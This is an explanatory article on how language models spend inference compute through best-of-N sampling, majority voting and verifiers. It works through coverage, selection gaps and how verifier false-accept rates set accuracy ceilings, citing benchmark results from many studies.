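# Best-of-N sampling and verification: how language models should spend compute at inference time

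## What are the two ways to spend extra compute on one answer?

Extra inference compute can go toward generating more candidate answers or toward checking and repairing existing ones. Inference compute, which many papers call "test-time compute", is the computation used to answer a question while the model's weights stay fixed. Best-of-N sampling is one of several methods that use more of it to get better answers from a language model. The model answers the same question N times, a verifier scores the answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A verifier here is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer, such as a set of software tests, a second model, or the same model with a different prompt.

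Asking the same question many times helps only because the answers differ. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question normally gets the same answer. More often the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Two responses to the same question can then diverge at a single word and end with different answers.

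Even in the strongest current models, results still vary widely between attempts at the same task. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives leaderboard figures for Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 percentage points higher when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds than when the model gets a single attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher. A user who wants one answer gets that benefit only if something picks out a successful attempt.

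### One problem, four procedures

A school maths problem shows how the procedures differ. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports answers to this problem from PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model. Under greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, failing to subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

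With a single sample, the user gets whatever answer that call produces. If the model solves a problem in a fraction p of its calls, its accuracy on that problem is p.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, makes several calls and returns the most common final answer. Suppose five calls end in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25 (these numbers are illustrative, as are the ones below). The vote returns 25. The correct answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where the correct answer still gets the most votes if the wrong ones scatter over many values. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If the calls end in 40, 40, 25, 40 and 25, the vote returns 40, and if the model's answers usually split this way, more calls only make the vote more likely to return 40. Voting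 also needs final answers that a program can match, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

Best-of-N could pass each full solution in the same unlucky pool (three 40s and two 25s) to a verifier. If the verifier gives higher scores to solutions that account for the last 15 miles, the system returns 25 even though 25 lost the vote. If the verifier scores one of the short, confidently worded subtractions highest, the system returns 40.

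The remaining procedure draws fewer samples and uses the rest of the budget for checking and revision. For example, the model might produce two candidate solutions in two calls, both ending in 40. In a third call it critiques one of them and finds the missing 15 miles, in a fourth it rewrites the solution and gets 25, and in a fifth it checks the rewrite. Neither voting nor best-of-N could have returned 25, because both candidates ended in 40.

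Revision can also make a correct answer wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the net effect in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* Let p be the accuracy of the initial answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy then changes by (1 − p)r − pd. With r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a model that starts at 60% gains 2 percentage points, and one that starts at 80% loses 4. Revision improves accuracy only while p is below r/(r + d), which is two thirds in this example, so for a given r, a more accurate generator needs a reviser with a lower d.

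Best-of-N already includes verification, because it needs some way to choose among the N answers. Even a vote is a crude verifier that scores each candidate by how many others agree with it. The procedures differ in how they divide the compute budget between producing candidates and judging or repairing them. Voting spends almost all of it on producing candidates. A verifier that writes a long critique of every candidate can use more compute than producing the candidates did, which is why *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) counts solutions and verifications toward the same budget.

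### Kinds of verifier

Some verifiers are ordinary programs. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes the proof checker as an oracle verifier, because any proof it accepts is correct. It classes unit tests as imperfect verifiers, because a program can pass them and still have a bug on inputs they don't cover.

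Most questions come with neither tests nor a formal proof, so the verifier has to be a model. Developers train a reward model to score answers, usually on human preferences or correctness labels. An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model, scores the finished answer as a whole, while a process verifier, or process reward model, scores each step of the solution. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a candidate before giving a verdict. Because that reasoning is sampled, a developer can spend extra compute running the verifier several times on one candidate and averaging the verdicts. In self-verification, the generator, which is the model that wrote the candidates, also judges them.

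Verifiers also differ in how a system uses their output. Stroebl and colleagues separate ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification in a narrower sense, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own against a standard of correctness. A ranker always returns a candidate, even when all of them are wrong, while a system that accepts or rejects can return nothing or keep sampling until a candidate passes.

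How a system chooses among candidates affects which verifier errors matter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses one system that picks at random among accepted candidates and another that submits the top-scoring one. The random pick is as good as the average accepted candidate. When N is large, the quality of the top-scoring pick depends on the few candidates with the highest scores, and a verifier that is decent on average may be more or less accurate on those.

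### Counting a verifier's errors

Take 100 candidates for one hard question. Ten are correct, and a verifier accepts or rejects each.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong candidates | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The true-accept rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Many papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 9 of 18, or 50%.

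A verifier that judges 90% of candidates correctly can still return a wrong answer half the time when wrong candidates outnumber correct ones nine to one. Out of 100 candidates, it would accept 9 of the 10 correct ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, for a precision of 50%. On an easier question with 50 correct candidates out of 100, it would accept, at the same rates, 45 correct and 5 wrong, for a precision of 90%. Precision therefore depends on the generator and the question as well as on the verifier.

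A verifier's false-accept rate also depends on the generator whose answers it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for measuring the rate on that generator's own errors. A verifier may catch random or synthetic mistakes very well and still miss the ones this generator tends to make.

Coverage, often written as pass@N in papers, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. It depends on the candidates, not the verifier. If each call on a question succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.10, coverage is 41% with five candidates, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

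The formula holds for one question at a time, and using a benchmark's average p gives a number that is too high. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple example. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, coverage after two tries is still 50%, but the formula gives 75% with an average p of 0.5. Iyengar reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Its average solve rate on problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, is 27%, which would mean 96% coverage at ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Its measured solve rates on the individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

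### Where the two selection methods came from

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set the standard form of best-of-N with a trained verifier. The OpenAI team collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, called GSM8K. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For a new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. Later papers such as *V-STaR* (2024) call this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model.

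A generator with 6 billion parameters and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. One example from the paper, described there as lightly cherry-picked, is to calculate a week's food for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms a day. The small model alone answered 49, and with the verifier it returned the correct answer, 147.

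Two limits were already visible. Some solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning but were still labeled correct in the training data. Accuracy also rose only up to about 400 candidates, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wider search was turning up wrong solutions that happened to score well.

Wang and colleagues then improved accuracy without a trained verifier. They drew 40 solutions per question and took the most common answer, which raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B, the weakest model they tried, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples brought most of the gain. They also tried ranking solutions by the probability the generator had assigned to them, but this helped much less than voting. After adjusting for length, PaLM-540B gave right and wrong solutions quite similar probabilities, so these were little help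 in choosing between them.

These results come from models that are long out of date. Yang and colleagues ran versions of the four procedures on models in use in 2026, counting every call toward the budget. On 60 competition maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% with a single answer, 78.3% with a vote between two, 86.7% when it wrote three answers and then chose among them, and 80.0% when it critiqued and revised one. The three-answer version used about three and a half times as much of the budget as the single answer. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B gained nothing from the extra compute, solving 51.7% with either a single answer or the vote and 50.0% with each of the other two procedures. Each problem is worth 1.7 points and each model had one run per problem, so only the ten-point gain deserves much attention, and it amounts to just six problems. The two-answer vote had little chance to help,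 since a tie went to the earlier answer.

### Coverage times selection

A system that selects from a pool gives a correct answer when the pool contains one and the system picks it. Iyengar and Yang and colleagues both write this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system selects a correct candidate, given that one exists)

Yang and colleagues describe the identity as elementary accounting, and it is useful for locating where a system loses answers. In Iyengar's analysis of samples from 2024, the accuracy of majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH stays near 43% while coverage climbs to 98%, so the vote picks a correct answer in only about 44% of the cases where the samples include one. The difference between coverage and delivered accuracy, 55 points here, is called the selection gap. The gap is smaller in newer work but has not closed. Buvanesh and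 colleagues had two recent small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, score their own pools of 128 candidates, and the best scoring method still averaged 14.3 points below coverage.

A better selection rule can yield many more correct answers from the same candidates. Yang and colleagues took the three programs that each of five models had written for each of 100 programming problems and changed only the rule for choosing one. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing by running the programs on the problems' public examples raised that to 453. Much of the gap came from judging calls that failed to return a usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

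Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that no selection rule can help where coverage is zero. Revision can still help because a rewritten solution is a new candidate, which counts towards coverage in this accounting.

The number of candidates can also affect both probabilities. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* illustrates the product with p = 0.10 and a selector that succeeds 88% of the time whenever a correct candidate exists. At ten candidates, 65% coverage becomes 57% accuracy, and accuracy can't exceed 88% however many candidates are sampled. This example simplifies by keeping the selector's success rate fixed. Each extra wrong candidate gives the verifier another chance to score a wrong answer above the right one, so a larger pool can raise coverage while lowering the odds of selecting a correct answer.

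## How far does drawing more samples go?

If a model can sometimes solve a problem, extra samples quickly raise the chance that at least one is correct. With a success rate of p per try, this chance, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N after N tries, so each further try multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p. At p = 0.10, 22 tries bring the chance of failure down to 10%, and 44 bring it to 1%. At p = 0.001, getting to 1% takes about 4,600 tries.

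The formula holds only if p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on public logs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, attempting 500 competition maths problems. Across five sessions of 256 attempts per problem, success rates varied little more than chance would produce.

Across a whole benchmark, coverage grows far more slowly because p differs so much between problems. In Iyengar's MATH example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches only 61% coverage at ten tries because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The other 84 make up 66% of the set, so ten tries already solve most of them, and further growth has to come mainly from the 44.

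### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how long coverage keeps rising as N grows. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), proofs in the formal language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real issues in software repositories, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts per issue. They used the same samples to estimate coverage at smaller N, by calculating the chance that a random subset of N samples contains a correct one.

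Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%, and Gemma-2B's on CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. But the Pythia models, which ranged up to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples.

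Several samples from a cheap model could also cost less than one from an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The shape of the curves still matters, although these models and prices are out of date.

On GSM8K and MATH, a sample counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference, so high coverage could come from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K solutions and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 had valid reasoning, and three of the other four were for a problem whose reference answer was wrong.

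For most models and tasks, the curve c ≈ exp(aN^b) fits the coverage c at N samples. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each model and task, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. Brown and colleagues describe this relationship as less exact than the scaling laws for training. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on the Lean proofs does not follow the curve closely.

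### Why the average follows a power law

Taking logarithms of the fitted curve gives a power law, with −log(c) proportional to N raised to a fixed negative power. When coverage is high, −log(c) is close to the share of problems still unsolved. On any single problem, though, the chance of failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. They used the Pythia samples on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that each problem's curve falls exponentially while the average follows a power law.

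The problems with very small p explain this. After N tries, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/N and has probably not solved those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N, and coverage grows only as fast as that share shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of solve rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions.

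If solve rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^N is 1/(N + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, which gives the same average solve rate, only 0.2% would remain after nine. Bay and Yearick calculate that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is twice as many at b = 1, four times as many at b = 0.5 and sixteen times as many at b = 0.25.

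Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed forecasting coverage by first fitting the distribution of single-try solve rates. On synthetic data, their method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary curve fitting. The advantage is less clear on real samples. When Iyengar extrapolated from 32 samples per problem to 8,192 on MATH and CodeContests, a plain power law missed coverage by 2.6 percentage points on average, and a related method based on the distribution of solve rates missed by 3.3.

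If p is zero for some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. In practice, a problem that no attempt solves may be faulty. The only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed in all 10,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

### Coverage after training for reasoning

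Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and changes the spread of p. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems and compared coverage before and after training, at up to 1,024 samples. Most often, especially in maths, the trained model did better with one sample but worse with 1,024, because training had made its usual successes more frequent and some rare ones rarer.

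On BoxNet, however, a task that Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved, training raised both single-try accuracy, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and coverage at 1,024 samples, from 34% to 51%. On CodeContests, training on maths alone and training on maths plus coding problems moved Qwen's coverage in opposite directions. A better single-try score therefore does not show whether a model has more or less to gain from heavy sampling.

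Part of the reason may be that the trained model uses fewer approaches. Cheng and colleagues sorted 16 responses to each of 240 questions by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or just rare in the base model.

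These are modest training runs on mid-sized models. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested finished reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, drawing 80 samples on each of 120 competition maths problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 solved 110 of the problems (91.7%) at least once. There is less evidence for the strongest closed models, as the Terminal-Bench figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stop at five attempts.

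### Adding a second model

When one model keeps failing the same problems, giving some of the samples to a second model helps only if the second can solve some of them. Suppose two models each always solve half of a benchmark's problems and never solve the other half. Together they cover 75% of the problems if their successes are unrelated, but only 50% if they solve the same half.

Real models are closer to the second case. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems and found a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, mixing the two models would have produced a gain of 5 percentage points, but the real gain was 1.6. Across the model pairs in the analysis, assuming independence overstated the gain by 2.8 points on average and by up to about 7.

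Iyengar proves that moving some samples from one model to a second raises coverage only if the second does better on the problems that the first would still fail after using the whole budget. A second model that does worse on average can therefore still be worth adding.

The same overlap appears among coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues, 26 were solved by none of 175 submitted systems, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of them. Some of these issues may have faulty tests, and the systems span several generations of models, so these counts don't measure what current models can do.

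### Why voting stops improving

Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, and coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried three ways of choosing a single answer: majority voting, taking the answer that a reward model scored highest, and voting weighted by reward scores. The method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar's figure of about 43% for majority voting comes from a later analysis of the same samples.

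Voting levels off because more samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. The table shows a question with two possible answers, where each vote is correct with probability p.

| Votes | Vote is correct, p = 0.6 | Vote is correct, p = 0.4 | Coverage, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | almost 100% |

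Bay and Yearick prove that as N grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems where that answer is correct. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, voting accuracy falls towards zero while coverage rises towards 100%.

In the logs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, voting raised accuracy from about 27% for a single sample to about 45%. That made it well worth using, but it had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples, while coverage reached 88% at 256. On GSM8K, voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off at 87%, with coverage at 100%.

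The 1B model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet the vote was right on 45%. On the other problems it got right, the wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to win with less than half the votes. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show that solve rates alone therefore cannot determine a vote's accuracy, which also depends on how often the wrong answers agree with each other.

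When a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, voting can help at first and then hurt as more samples are drawn. With two-answer questions again, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.45, a single answer is right 67.5% of the time and a vote of three 69.9%, but a very large vote approaches 50% because it gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing this kind of reversal in 2024, and proves that some mixtures make accuracy change direction infinitely many times as the vote grows.

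Measured losses tend to be smaller than those in these examples. In Bay and Yearick's logs, the average over all problems flattens but does not clearly fall. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting is neutral or harmful on hard questions. On hard questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, voting changed GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by −1 percentage point, with an interval from −4 to +2. Even in the 20% of GPT-4.1's GPQA runs with the most agreement, the consensus was right only 59% of the time.

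The gap between voting and coverage remains in newer reasoning models. In Hariri and colleagues' data, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 solved 110 of 120 problems at least once, but voting got only 94 right (78.3%). A perfect verifier would recover the other 16, while one that accepts some wrong answers would have its own limit on accuracy.

### Choosing the most confident answer

When answers cannot be matched for a vote, as with essays or programs, a system can return the response the model generated with the most confidence. This needs no second model, because the confidence score comes from probabilities the generator already computes. The score is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token in most steps.

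Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that picking the sample with the highest confidence score works on average but fails on hard tasks. Across LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B's correct programs had higher average confidence than its wrong ones. But on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79. Extremely high scores were also more common among the wrong programs, and those are the scores that get selected when you pick the maximum.

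The next table gives accuracy when the system chooses among 64 responses. HMMT is a set of competition maths problems. The last column uses a score that Kong and colleagues propose instead.

| Model and task | Single response | Most confident | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, LiveCodeBench | 65.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 76.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-80B-Next-Instruct, HMMT | 52.6% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
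| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B-Distill, LiveCodeBench | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% |

Picking the most confident response did worse than picking one at random in seven of the eight model-task combinations tested, though some of the differences were within the noise. In the eighth, the distilled DeepSeek model gained 7 points.

The proposed score is higher for responses in which the model's confidence starts low and ends high. It is the average confidence over the last fifth of the reasoning minus three times the average over an early fifth. Kong and colleagues argue that early confidence on a hard problem often means that the model has committed to one approach without considering others. Despite 64 times the sampling, the gains over a single response are mostly small, and one row of the table shows no gain. On LiveCodeBench problems that the models solved less than 20% of the time, the new score ranked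 a correct response above a wrong one about 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

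## What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers?

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits accuracy. Extra samples bring accuracy closer to the limit but can't raise the limit, because each new candidate is another chance to accept a wrong answer as well as a right one. Iyengar derives a formula for the limit and how fast accuracy approaches it.

### The success formula

Suppose a system draws N candidate answers to one question and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Accuracy depends on the generator's solve rate p, the verifier's true-accept rate τ and its false-accept rate f.

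Let a = τp be the probability that a single candidate is both correct and accepted. The probability that it is wrong and accepted is f(1 − p), so the verifier accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

Picking at random among the accepted candidates gives the same accuracy as submitting the earliest one, because the candidates come in no particular order. The system therefore succeeds with candidate k when the verifier rejects the k − 1 candidates before it and candidate k is both correct and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Summing over every position from 1 to N gives a geometric series:

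P(success) = a + a(1 − s) + ... + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The term 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other term, a/s, is the verifier's precision on this question. It doesn't depend on N, so accuracy levels off at a/s.

With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.18, s is 0.26 and the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. At 16 candidates, coverage is 97% but success is 69%, within a percentage point of the ceiling. More samples cannot raise the ceiling, but halving f to 0.05 raises it to 82%.

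| Candidates | Coverage | Success, f = 0.1 | Success, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% | 71% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 80% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 69% | 82% |

With a single candidate, the verifier lowers accuracy from 20% to 18%, because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and the system has nothing else to submit. Iyengar found a larger loss in practice for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering single attempts through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

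The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) × τ/f. In the example, they are 1/4 × 9, or 9 to 4, which gives the 69% ceiling. Halving f doubles the odds, while raising τ from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ceiling only to 71%. For a harder question with p = 0.02, the original verifier's ceiling is 16%, although 100 samples would give 87% coverage.

False accepts do little harm when N is small. Iyengar proves that they lower accuracy by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that has the same true-accept rate and never accepts a wrong answer. In the example with f = 0.1, the loss with two candidates is 1.4 percentage points.

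The formula assumes that candidates for the same question are independent, so it can be inaccurate when a generator keeps producing near-copies of the same answer. It also applies to one question at a time, and f can differ greatly between questions. For most CodeContests problems, the public tests accept no wrong programs, but for a few they accept many. Accuracy on the first group can keep rising with coverage, so the benchmark average can keep rising after the problems with weak tests have reached their accuracy ceilings.

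Iyengar tested the formula by fitting it to small samples and predicting accuracy at up to 8,192 candidates per problem. With a simulated verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers on average, the formula was off by 1.9 percentage points. A power law, which keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, was off by 7.6. With the real CodeContests tests, the formula was off by 2.1 points and the power law by 2.8. Those tests rarely accept a wrong program, so the ceiling makes less difference.

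### Unit tests as the verifier

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and extended versions of both sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was the strongest.

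They left out tasks where a program could pass the extended tests and fail the original ones. On the remaining tasks the verifier accepts every correct program, so τ is 1 and false accepts are the only possible errors. False accepts were common, and the original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks.

One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early open code model, wrote a function that also turned every number into an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. Other wrong programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

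The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even with an unlimited budget, resampling can only raise a model's accuracy to the share of its accepted programs that are correct, averaged over the tasks. For many of the weaker models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program, so no amount of resampling would let them match it under these tests. The limits for the weakest models are uncertain, because Cohere's Command Light produced no passing program for a substantial share of HumanEval tasks even in 1,000 attempts.

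GPT-4o is no longer a strong model, and both benchmarks consist of simple tasks with limited tests, so which models failed to match GPT-4o is now of historical interest. The comparison still applies to any pair of models. A weak model can't match the accuracy of a single answer from a strong model if that accuracy is higher than the weak model's precision after verification. Better tests can change the outcome by raising the weak model's precision.

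### When a wrong answer is worse than none

In the formula, the success rate never falls as N grows. The formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, but a program with a hidden bug may do more damage than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 for returning nothing and a penalty for returning a wrong program. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points and, for each, found the number of attempts that gave the highest average score on HumanEval.

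With a penalty of 4 points for accepting a wrong answer, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted, even though the calculation ignored the compute used. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

The score peaks because the tasks differ in difficulty. On a single task, each attempt has the same chance of success, so an accepted program is equally likely to be correct whether it comes from the first attempt or the fiftieth. Across many tasks, the easy ones get an accepted program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where accepted programs are more often wrong.

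Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the set. The model's attempts succeed 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. The following table shows the results for the first three attempts, calculated from these values.

| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted program | Share of those that are hard | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
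|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |

If a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, another attempt raises the expected score only while an accepted program has a better than c/(1 + c) chance of being correct. For c = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the system should stop after two attempts. For c = 2, it is 67%, so the system should stop after one. For c = 10, it is 91%, and even the first attempt loses points on average.

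These optima depend heavily on the model and the penalty. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more gradually with extra attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher at low penalties. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they did not estimate a realistic penalty for any application. Their results show that a penalty can make a small N best, but the results don't support a general limit such as ten attempts.

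### Do stronger models get more wrong answers past the tests?

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false accepts at a higher rate. Iyengar used their HumanEval samples and found a false-accept rate that rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by this rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by single-sample accuracy. Ten models on MBPP show the same pattern. Iyengar calls this a replication of the earlier result, although the two trends seem to be opposite.

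Both rates can be correct because they have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the fraction of accepted programs that were wrong, which is one minus precision. Iyengar measured the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which is the false-accept rate f.

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The false-accept rates below are the ones Iyengar measured for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, while the solve rates of 10% and 90% are illustrative.

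| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often as the weak model's, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable. The weak model's accepted programs would be more reliable if, going from the weak model to the strong one, the false-accept rate rose by a larger factor than the odds of a wrong program fell.

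A likely reason for the rise is that a weak model's errors tend to be crude enough for any test to catch, while a strong model's errors are more often in rare cases that the tests don't cover. The tasks may also contribute, since GPT-4o's wrong programs come from fewer tasks, which may be the ones with unclear instructions or poor tests.

A developer who assumed Vicuna's rate of 1.5% for the strong model in the table would estimate about 2 wrong programs per 1,000 accepted, when the real figure is about 33.

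If a verifier gives a score, setting a separate threshold for each generator can stop a larger model's wrong answers from passing more often than a smaller model's. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about the number expected by chance.

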